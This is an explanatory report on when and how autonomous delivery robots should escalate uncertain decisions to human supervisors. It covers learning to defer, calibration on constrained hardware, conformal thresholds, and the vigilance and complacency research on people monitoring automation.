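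A robot that asks for help when it is least confident will send the glare case, but the person can barely help because they see the same bad picture. Sending the police tape case instead would save 7 units each time.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras and colleagues (2017) developed learning to defer, a method for training a model to decide when to pass a case to a person. Older methods, known as rejection learning, give the model a fixed penalty for passing a case on. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on how well the person is likely to do on that case, so training encourages the model to keep cases the person is likely to get wrong. In their experiments, the model that learned to defer was more accurate than a rejection model at every rate of deferral. The best versions also did better than either the human decision-maker or an ordinary model working alone.

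Training such a system is awkward because it must either answer or defer, while training works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the true measure of error with a smoother one that a computer can minimise. They proved that, in principle, minimising the substitute also leads to the best division of work. Their method learns both how to answer and when to defer using only samples of the expert's past decisions.

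The same idea applies when the helper is a larger model. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains a small program to identify cases where the small model is wrong and the large one is right, because sending the large model a case that both would get wrong gains nothing.

Learning to defer requires records of what people decided on the same kinds of input. A new fleet has few such records, and they go out of date as supervisors gain experience or the video quality changes. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods, including those that allow for limited staff, learn from a fixed set of past data. The paper's method instead learns each person's or model's strengths during operation and keeps their workloads within long-run limits.

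Learning to defer may matter more for small models than for large ones. *Removable Defects* cites a proof that when a model is restricted in what it can represent, the best rule for declining isn't a threshold on the model's own confidence, so a separate function has to detect the tasks it should decline. The paper also argues that recognising a task as too hard takes far less computing than solving it. If so, a robot with too little computing power to interpret an unusual junction might still be able to run a program that recognises one.

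### What confidence costs to compute

Suppose one pass through a robot's model takes 30 milliseconds, and the robot must choose an action every 100 milliseconds. At most three passes fit, leaving 10 milliseconds for everything else. An ensemble runs several separately trained models and uses disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. With five models, it would take 150 milliseconds and need memory for all five.

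The alternative that needs the least computation is to use the probabilities the model already produces in a single pass, but these are often overconfident, particularly when the input differs from the training data. An early-exit network, which has extra output points partway through, is a middle option. The device can stop early on easy inputs to save time, or compare the answers from different depths as a kind of ensemble.

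*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) tested these methods on two microcontrollers, both far smaller than the robot's board. The smaller chip had 256 KB of storage and 64 KB of working memory. An ordinary ensemble for classifying small photographs was 1.9 KB too large for it, and an early-exit ensemble for the same task was 270 KB too large. The paper's own design uses early exits during training, then removes them and keeps a few small output layers. It fitted on the smaller chip, and on the larger one it ran 47% faster than the ordinary ensemble and 31% faster than the early-exit ensemble.

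The ensemble's confidence was the best calibrated on photographs, with an error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the new design and 4.9 for the unmodified model. On spoken commands, the ensemble was worse calibrated than the unmodified model, so more computing doesn't guarantee better calibration.

Bad conditions affected calibration much more than the choice of method did. When Ghanathe and Wilton used photographs degraded by fog, noise and blur, the calibration error rose from about 6 points to 43 for their largest network and from about 3 to 28 for their smallest, so a small network isn't necessarily more overconfident than a large one. A robot calibrated on clear days may be badly overconfident in a storm.

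A system can save computing power by running the extra models only on doubtful cases. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) does this for cases near the boundary between accepting and rejecting an answer. A robot could make one pass every cycle and two more only when the first result is close to 96%. This saves energy on average, but the robot must still be able to finish all three passes within 100 milliseconds.

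Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It isn't another source of confidence scores, but a way to set a threshold on scores from any method so that the system reaches a chosen success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots whose plans came from a language model. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Collect several hundred example situations, say 400, and label the correct action in each.
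2. For each example, subtract the model's confidence in the correct action from 1. High scores mark examples where the model gave the right answer little weight.
3. For a target of 85%, put the scores in order and take number 341, which is 85% of 401 rounded up. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. In a new situation, keep every action in which the model has at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%, confidence.
5. Act if one action remains, and ask if more than one does.

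If the robot gives 60% to "cross", 35% to "wait" and 5% to "go round", it keeps the first two actions and asks for help. On average over new situations, the actions it keeps will include the correct one at least 85% of the time, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The method adds almost no computing on the device. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single decisions and four hours for sequences of decisions.

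The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples, and a storm or a move to another city would change that mix. It is also an average, so a fleet that succeeds 85% of the time overall might still fail half the time at one junction.

Early-exit networks can use a similar technique. *SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a cut-off for each exit that keeps the error rate among the answers accepted there below a target, which the usual cut-offs don't ensure. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) instead limits how much worse an early answer may be than the full network's. When there are no labelled examples, it measures agreement with the full network, so it can't detect errors that the early exit and the full network share.

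| Method | Extra work per decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass score | Almost none | Often overconfident in unfamiliar conditions |
| Ensemble | One pass and one stored model per member | May miss the deadline or not fit in memory |
| Early-exit network | Small extra layers, though stopping early can save time | The extra layers may not fit on the smallest chips |
| Conformal threshold on any score | Almost none, after labelling examples | Guarantee fails when conditions change |

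Compressing a model to fit on a device can worsen its calibration. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which storing a language model's parameters in 4 bits increased its calibration error. The effect was greatest where the original model was already unsure, which is where the escalation threshold matters most. The paper also cites research that found developers could correct the errors afterwards.

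Pruning, which removes parts of a model, can also worsen calibration. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing some of the layers that relate words to one another worsened calibration in two families of language models, sometimes without a matching change in accuracy. For image models, *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (2023) found that pruning worsened calibration, but that storing parameters in fewer bits left it unchanged or improved it. An operator should therefore set the threshold using the compressed model that runs on the robot, even if the original was well calibrated.

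### From the local model to a larger model to a person

Many machines can consult a larger remote model before they ask a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) judges such a chain by a single total:

chance of an error without asking a person + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × chance of asking a person

The operator chooses the two λs, which are penalties. In the delivery example, suppose that consulting the remote model adds a penalty of 0.2 units. When the model is confident, it is right 98% of the time, so its errors add 2 units on average. When it isn't confident, the case goes to a person, which adds 4. If the model settles 70% of cases, the average penalty is 0.2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.8, compared with 4 for going straight to a person. Consulting the model first lowers the average penalty as long as it settles more than a tenth of the cases.

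For some kinds of case, asking a larger model won't help. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) notes that small and large models are often unsure about the same things. When the small model's uncertainty predicts the large model's, the machine can skip the large model and save money and time.

*VLA Handover* (2026) measures how often a robot might call on a remote model. The robot runs a small vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. When a detector predicts failure, a larger VLA model on a server takes over. In tests on four sets of simulated tasks, the larger model took over in 21% to 71% of attempts. It completed at least 74% of the tasks it took over in three of the sets, but only 49% in the set with the longest tasks.

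Handing over to the server took fewer requests than leaving it in control throughout. It took 23% to 51% as many in three sets of tasks and 66% as many in the set with the longest tasks. Failed handovers used a large share of these requests because the larger model kept trying until time ran out. In the longest tasks, they accounted for 63% of requests, and without them the average would have fallen from 19 requests per attempt to 7. That saving was calculated in hindsight, and a real robot would have to predict which handovers would fail. Those attempts might be good ones to pass to a person early.

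If the link fails, the robot has to choose between acting and its fallback, which requires a different threshold. Suppose stopping at the kerb means a loss of 5 units because the delivery is late. The robot should then act only if the expected loss from acting, 100 × (1 − p), is less than 5, which means its confidence p must be above 95%. If it is halfway across the road and stopping there means a loss of 40, it should carry on if its confidence is above 60%. The robot has to store these thresholds on board because it can't look them up once the link is down.

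A slow link can also make advice out of date by the time it arrives. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a robot that receives general information about its task from a server and works out its movements from its latest camera images. The robot coped with all the delays tested, but the paper warns that a long disconnection can make even general information out of date, and recommends timestamps and a fallback that runs on the robot. For the same reason, a robot should discard a supervisor's "clear to cross" if it arrives after the traffic has changed.

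### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues' 2023 experiments remain useful, although their language models are now several generations old, because people answered the robots' requests for help. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions. It completed 38% of trials without help and 74% with help, just below the 75% target, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler threshold for asking, it had a similar success rate but asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

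Published help-request rates are hard to compare because rates per step differ greatly from rates per trial. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps in which the robot stops or asks for help. It recommends publishing the rate with details of the detector and the calibration data, because the rate depends heavily on both.

Ren and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. It chose the right plan in 87% of trials, slightly above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out and that the person answers correctly. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials. When the researchers repeated the planning part with a different language model whose choices were biased, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help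 rose to 86% of trials. A small local model might also need to ask supervisors for help more often to keep the same share of correct plans.

A choice among a few written plans is easier to monitor than continuous movement, where an error may build up gradually. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small detector, with about 300,000 parameters, for a vision-language-action (VLA) model controlling a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The detector tracked how the model's uncertainty changed within each burst of movement. It found 78% of the moments when an expert judged that the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. Conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score found a similar share, but only about a third of their requests were justified.

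In a real-time test, the detector made an average of 7.1 requests per failed attempt and 0.7 per successful one. But most attempts by a working fleet succeed, so most requests can still come from successful attempts. If 95 of 100 attempts would succeed without help, those 95 produce about 67 requests and the five failures produce about 35. If a supervisor solved each failure at the first request, the failures would produce only five requests, and more than nine in ten of all requests would come from attempts that needed no help. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded made 0.1 requests per successful attempt, but missed more of the moments when help was needed. Nobody helped the robot during these tests, so they don't show how much help would have improved its success rate.

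Other researchers have worked on better scores for VLAs. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found the models poorly calibrated and proposed two lightweight remedies. One combines the model's confidence across differently worded versions of an instruction, which requires extra passes. The other applies Platt scaling separately to each part of the robot's action. *SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the VLA's internal signals and uses a conformal threshold to decide when to raise an alarm. It also works on tasks that were not in its training data. *VLAConf* (2026) also uses internal signals and avoids repeated passes, which suits a robot with little time.

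An accurate alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a study that predicted a vision-language-action model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. The paper's own analysis also found that recovery was the bottleneck. The robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in another 19%. A supervisor could probably correct many of these errors with a short instruction, whereas a failed grip might require remote control.

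Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask for help when an answer is likely to improve the result. They used records of past interventions, including how helpful each one was and how much progress the robot made alone. In tests with people and a physical robot, the method reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without making experts perform worse.

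Help from a person can also reduce later requests for help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a person takes over the robot's arm while the software keeps calculating the movement it would have made. The difference between the two movements becomes training data for a small add-on model, which learns when the robot needs correcting and how to correct it.

### What to put in a request

A supervisor can answer quickly only if the request contains the right information, and a slow link limits how much the machine can send. At 100 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 4 seconds to send, while a proposed path of 20 points, at 8 bytes each, takes about a hundredth of a second. The link may be too slow for usable live video.

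The wording of a request for help should depend on what the supervisor can see. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a method called inverse semantics, in which the robot chooses the words most likely to lead the listener to the right action. "I am blocked" might be enough for a passer-by standing beside the robot. A supervisor at a screen needs something like "A van covers the left half of the pavement, and the cycle lane beside it looks empty". *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) reviews research in which robots that asked about the specific difficulty did better than those that only asked people to reword their instructions.

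A yes-or-no question such as "May I use the cycle lane?" takes little data and a second or two to answer. But a "no" leaves the robot stuck, and a "yes" doesn't specify how far to go or when to return to the pavement. This kind of question also works only if the robot has identified the right problem. A supervisor who sees only a question about the van may approve the move without noticing a cyclist behind.

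A suggested path drawn on a picture lets the supervisor check the whole manoeuvre. In *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023), a stuck vehicle offers several paths and shows which of its normal operating limits each would change. The supervisor only has to decide whether to allow the change. The machine should also offer "none of these", as Ren and colleagues' robots did, so that the supervisor isn't forced to approve a bad option.

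If no suggestion works, the supervisor can set a series of points for the vehicle to follow. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe the steps. The supervisor places the points, confirms the route and watches the vehicle follow it. Remote driving has an extra step at the end, when the supervisor guides the vehicle to a safe state so that it can drive itself again.

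There is less evidence about which form of guidance works best. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided automated vehicles through roadworks, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. They clearly preferred path planning to trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance, but this doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes with it.

For the delivery fleet, a sensible request over a slow link might start with the robot's position, its question and two or three suggested paths. The robot could then send a small picture of the whole scene, since it might crop out something relevant, followed by a sharper picture of the part it can't interpret. The request should also state how long the robot can wait and what it will do if nobody answers, so that a supervisor with several requests open can see which robot is about to stop in the road.

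## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

Errors that a robot makes with high confidence don't trigger a request for help, so a person has to spot them unprompted. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people do this, mostly with radar displays, aircraft gauges and simulated vehicles.

### How attention declines

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more of them as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35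 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 42 such studies, which found that people got worse at telling targets from non-targets over a session. The average effect size was 0.71, which is the drop divided by a measure of random variation, not a percentage increase in missed targets.

Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. People may become worse at telling a fault from normal running, or they may see the difference as well as before but become more reluctant to report it. They may also stop looking for a few seconds at a time. *Beyond detection rate* points out that counting detections can't separate these explanations. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a newer method, the apparent loss of ability disappeared and the results pointed to lapses instead. What an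 operator should do depends on the cause. A sharper picture might help people see faults, and a quick, blame-free way to report doubts might make them less reluctant, while lapses call for breaks.

When faults or other targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them and take longer to report the rest. One reason is that people report targets less readily when they expect fewer of them. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds, and between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk. When larger disks were more common, people found a larger share of them but also made more false reports.

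People also do worse when they don't know where a fault will appear, and they tend to watch the places where faults are most likely. A supervisor might watch the robot that got stuck yesterday and miss an error by another one. In some experiments with 6 to 36 places to watch, performance hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many targets throughout. A supervisor whose performance stays steady over a shift may therefore still be missing many errors.

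People detect a signal more reliably the longer it lasts, up to about four seconds. If a slow link delivers a new picture only every few seconds, a supervisor could see an error in just one blurred picture.

### When the machine is usually right

Supervisors usually have other work to do and a machine that needs no correction. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) recreated these conditions in a flight simulation, where people did other tasks by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures, an effect the paper calls complacency.

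When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks. A supervisor who is helping one robot round a van can't also watch the other 33, so an operator who wants continuous watching should probably give that job to someone who isn't answering requests. That person would still face the decline that Mackworth measured.

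People who leave a task to a machine can also lose track of its state. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. It used a correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 means every increase in automation went with a higher score.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
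|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the gains and losses were. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

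The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared machines that only provide information with machines that also choose what to do. In these experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure, although only two of the six seem to have measured this. The trade-off probably arises because having to choose an action makes people keep track of the situation. A robot that points out a gap in the traffic and lets the supervisor decide when to cross should therefore leave the supervisor better prepared for a failure than a robot that crosses unless someone objects. However, the first robot takes up the supervisor's time at every crossing.

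### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She thought people were badly suited to both jobs.

She argued that nobody can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a robot that corrects its steering for a failing motor may look normal on video until the motor stops.

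Taking over from automation requires an up-to-date picture of the process and skills that fade without practice. Workers who controlled industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and generally faces an unusual problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most investment in training.

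The experiments support much of Bainbridge's argument. People tend to perform worse after automation fails if they have had more of it, and most of the decline in attention occurs within half an hour. But Bainbridge called effective watching beyond that point "impossible", which overstates the loss of about 10% in Mackworth's test. The experiments provide little evidence about fading skills, because participants who learned a task that morning have no long-practised skill to lose.

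Her argument also does not imply that a less reliable machine would be safer. Suppose a robot makes an error in 1 crossing in 100 and supervisors catch 80% of the errors. They then miss errors in 2 of every 1,000 crossings. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1 in 1,000 and bored supervisors catch only half, they miss errors in 1 of every 2,000 crossings, a quarter as many as before. The better model would do more harm only if it made the missed errors much harder to recover from, for instance because nobody remembered how to drive the robot remotely.

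### When most alarms are false

Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, and even "alarms on alarms". However, when faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 crossing decision in 1,000 is a fault, and that a detector catches 95% of faults but also sounds for 5% of sound decisions. In 1,000 decisions,

real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

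false alarms = 999 × 0.05 = 49.95

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ 50.9 = 1.9%, or about 1 in 54

The imaginary fleet makes 1,000 crossing decisions an hour, so its supervisors would get about 51 alarms an hour. At 90 seconds each, the alarms would take 76 minutes of work every hour, more than one person could handle. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

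By contrast, only about 1 in 19,000 of the decisions that raise no alarm would be a fault. A busy supervisor therefore has good reason not to check them, which partly explains why complacency is hard to reduce through training.

After many false alarms, people respond to an alarm more slowly or ignore it. After it misses events, they stop trusting its silence and spend more time checking for themselves, which takes attention from their other work. Experiments can vary the balance between false alarms and misses by changing the detector's threshold. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson did this in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006), using a drone simulator in which software looked for military targets alongside the operator. Such studies have tended to find false alarms more damaging overall, as they may reduce trust in both the alarm and its silence, while misses mainly reduce trust in the silence.

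Fewer alarms are not always better, because one missed fault may do far more harm than a wasted minute. The better setting depends on how supervisors respond. In a twelve-hour day the fleet would have about 12 faults. The detector above would flag 11.4 of them among 611 alarms. A stricter setting that catches only 80% of faults, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, would flag 9.6 among 70 alarms. If supervisors deal correctly with 95% of the real alarms from the stricter setting, they stop about nine faults a day. To stop more with the more sensitive detector, they would have to deal correctly with more than 80% of its real alarms, despite about 600 false ones a day.

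A second check can reduce false alarms without changing the detector. If a larger remote model examined every alarm with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, more than a quarter of the alarms that reached a person would be real. The two checks together would miss about 10% of faults instead of 5%. The gain would be smaller if the two models shared some mistakes.

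People do better without an aid if it is too unreliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold at a reliability of about 75%, drawing partly on Wickens and Dixon (2007). People with a more reliable aid do better than they would alone, but worse than if they relied on it completely. They may keep using an aid even when its reliability is below the threshold.

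The 75% figure is a poor guide when faults are rare. The detector that produces 53 false alarms for every real one is right in 95% of decisions, well above 75%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. Before buying a detector, an operator should ask how many alarms an hour it would produce and what share of faults it would catch at the fleet's own fault rate.

### One person watching several vehicles

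Watching is a separate task with its own limit, but the fan-out formula assumes that a supervisor is either helping a robot or free to help one. Bogg and Birrell (2025) tried to measure the limit on watching in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. Each of their 24 participants watched simulated automated vehicles drive around Coventry, in four 15-minute trials with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. They only had to spot vehicles that needed help and assign them to another operator.

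Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, participants tended to micromanage, misjudging situations and handing over vehicles that didn't need it. A supervisor with too little to do can therefore create work for others. If a fleet has separate watchers, it may make sense to use fewer of them or give them other work on night shifts when few robots are on the street.

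The evidence conflicts on whether people can manage nine vehicles. The paper reports that they could do so temporarily "without significant performance degradation", but according to a summary from Coventry University, performance dropped considerably. With only 24 participants, a real drop could fail to reach statistical significance, so it is safer to assume that nine is too many for routine work. The summary also gives an average response time of 13 seconds, in which a pavement robot at its top speed of 5 metres per second would travel 65 metres. A supervisor who takes that long to respond can rescue a stopped robot but can't prevent a collision.

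Problems were also much more frequent than they would be in most working fleets. Each vehicle produced a situation that invited intervention about every ten minutes, compared with one request every 50 minutes in the imaginary delivery fleet. People watching five reliable vehicles for a whole shift might get bored, as the participants watching three may have.

Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) used the same trials to study what prompts people to step in. A vehicle's video normally gained an amber border after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. The researchers left the border out in the last event of each trial, expecting people to miss more problems. Participants instead stepped in more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the border had reassured people that the vehicle knew its situation. Tiredness or impatience could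 also have contributed, because the missing border always came at the end of a trial.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when the screen showed no progress. A delivery robot waiting for a customer could prevent some unnecessary interventions by sending a short update, which needs very little data.

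The vehicle's own message had the strongest effect. People intervened in 92% of cases when the vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone in 94% of cases when it didn't. Most of the vehicles that sent no request were fine, so the 94% figure doesn't show how often people would catch a vehicle that failed to request help it needed. But it does suggest that many supervisors follow the vehicle's message, which is a problem if a small on-board model is badly calibrated.

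Drones may be harder to watch than ground vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), hazards could appear in 8 positions around a ground vehicle or in 14 positions around a drone, spread over three altitudes. People reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. The difference in altitude or the larger number of positions could explain this.

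*FleetScape* (2026) tested a three-dimensional display for drone fleets of three sizes. The researchers used a standard measure of awareness, pausing the simulation at intervals to ask pilots what was happening. Pilots knew less about the state of individual drones with the larger fleets than with a fleet of five, but their knowledge of the mission's progress showed no clear trend. A supervisor might therefore know that deliveries are on schedule without knowing that one robot's battery is nearly flat. In the roadworks experiment by Colley and colleagues, vehicles spent the most time neglected when four sent requests for help at once.

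In a field study funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, one person managed more than 100 ground and aerial vehicles, which seems to conflict with these single-digit limits. IEEE Spectrum reported that controllers were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly demanding exercise. That figure measures workload, not how well controllers detected errors. A controller can feel comfortable with 100 vehicles because the vehicles handle most of the work, and still fail to notice when one of them makes a mistake.

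### Students, short sessions and frequent faults

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. The results didn't differ clearly between students and experts, but only three of the experiments used experts. Larger samples don't make up for participants' lack of experience. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested how training, reliability and workload affect complacency in 120 people, but none were pilots and they had at most an hour's training on the automation. Experienced supervisors, by contrast, may know which errors to expect and where to look for them.

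Short sessions probably make people look more watchful than they would be at work. A participant who has used a system for 20 minutes has had little time to learn that it almost never fails, while a supervisor may go weeks without seeing a serious error. Researchers also need enough faults to measure how well people detect them, and early vigilance experiments often had about 30 an hour. Participants know that a fault will occur soon and that researchers are recording whether they notice it.

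Participants in laboratory experiments have nothing at stake and may have no training in how to respond. Laboratory results are therefore more useful for comparing two arrangements than for predicting what share of errors a particular control room will miss.

### What helps people stay alert

Mackworth found that urging participants to be especially attentive didn't prevent their performance from declining. A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, and a phone call also helped. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed targets and the slowing of reactions. Klein and Feltmate report no single effect size for breaks that would allow a fair comparison of the two break schedules.

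Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes take up a tenth of a supervisor's time, so a fleet with five people watching would need about half a person more. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour away from the screens would require ten people, unless they spend the time away on useful work such as answering requests or checking old decisions. Switching tasks this way saves wages, but supervisors have to work out again what each robot is doing when they return. This matters less for pavement robots, whose problems are mostly separate, than for the industrial plants that Bainbridge described.

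Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. A control room can rarely give this feedback using real errors, because nobody knows about the ones that everyone missed. One solution is to plant test faults, for example by occasionally showing a recorded clip in which a robot misreads a crossing. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage.

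If an operator inserts 60 test faults in a day and supervisors catch 48, it can estimate their detection rate at about 80%, give or take 10 percentage points. With one real unflagged error a day, the same measurement would take two months and would leave out every error that nobody found. Test faults also make faults more frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent targets did better in later tests, even when the targets in those tests were rare.

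Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because people would stop trusting the system and do its work themselves. Test clips may avoid this if supervisors are later told they were tests, since the robot's own record stays the same. But test faults probably make people more likely to report faults that aren't there, as the more frequent disks did in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. An operator should therefore count unnecessary interventions as well as detections. It is still uncertain how much test faults would improve detection of real errors in a robot fleet.

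Adaptive task allocation means moving work between person and machine as conditions change. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested it in a flight simulation where participants had been detecting few of the automation's failures. They had participants do the automated task by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to the machine. Afterwards, these participants detected significantly more failures than those whose task had stayed automated. In the delivery fleet, each supervisor could guide a robot through a few crossings by hand during a quiet part of the shift, which would also maintain their remote driving skills. They should do this only where the link is good and the robot can still brake for itself.

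## Experiments on shared decisions and second checkers

A robot that asks for help usually sends a suggestion with its question, so the robot and the supervisor share the decision. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this kind of sharing, mostly with software that classifies images or documents. Whether sharing improves results depends on what they compare it with.

### Person and AI together or apart

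*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (effect size, Hedges' g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
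|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant. Most of a robot's requests are decision tasks, such as choosing whether to cross or wait. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a supervisor does.

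Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Hardly any of these studies were in the earlier analysis, so the loss isn't just a result of older software. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody found.

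The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one control room.

A fleet with limited local compute may fall in the favourable group, because a person is more likely to outperform a small model than a large one. An operator can check this by having supervisors judge a few hundred recorded junctions without seeing the robot's answers, then comparing their accuracy with the robot's.

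### Telling which answers are wrong

A person improves on a machine only by correcting more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. Suppose the machine is right in a share A of cases. The person corrects a share r of its errors and wrongly overrules a share w of its correct answers. Then

pair's accuracy = A + (1 − A) × r − A × w

The pair does better than the machine alone only if r ÷ w is greater than A ÷ (1 − A), where A is the share of answers the machine gets right, r is the chance that the person overrules a wrong answer, and w is the chance that they overrule a right one. If the machine is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than about 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 98% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely.

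Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the same experiment on several tasks, using mock AI answers with a fixed accuracy. In two of the tasks the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

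In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. In the review task, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This would explain the pattern, but their analysis didn't test it directly.

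Accuracy counts all errors equally, which is misleading when a robot crosses streets. Suppose the robot is right in 98% of its decisions to cross, and a supervisor checks 1,000 of them, catching 80% of the errors and wrongly stopping 2% of the safe crossings. The supervisor corrects 16 errors and adds about 20, so accuracy falls slightly. But if an error does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary wait at the kerb does 5, the supervisor prevents 1,600 units of harm and causes about 98. If each check counts as a burden of 2 units, checking all 1,000 crossings adds 2,000 units, more than the net benefit of about 1,500, so checking is worthwhile only for crossings where errors are more likely.

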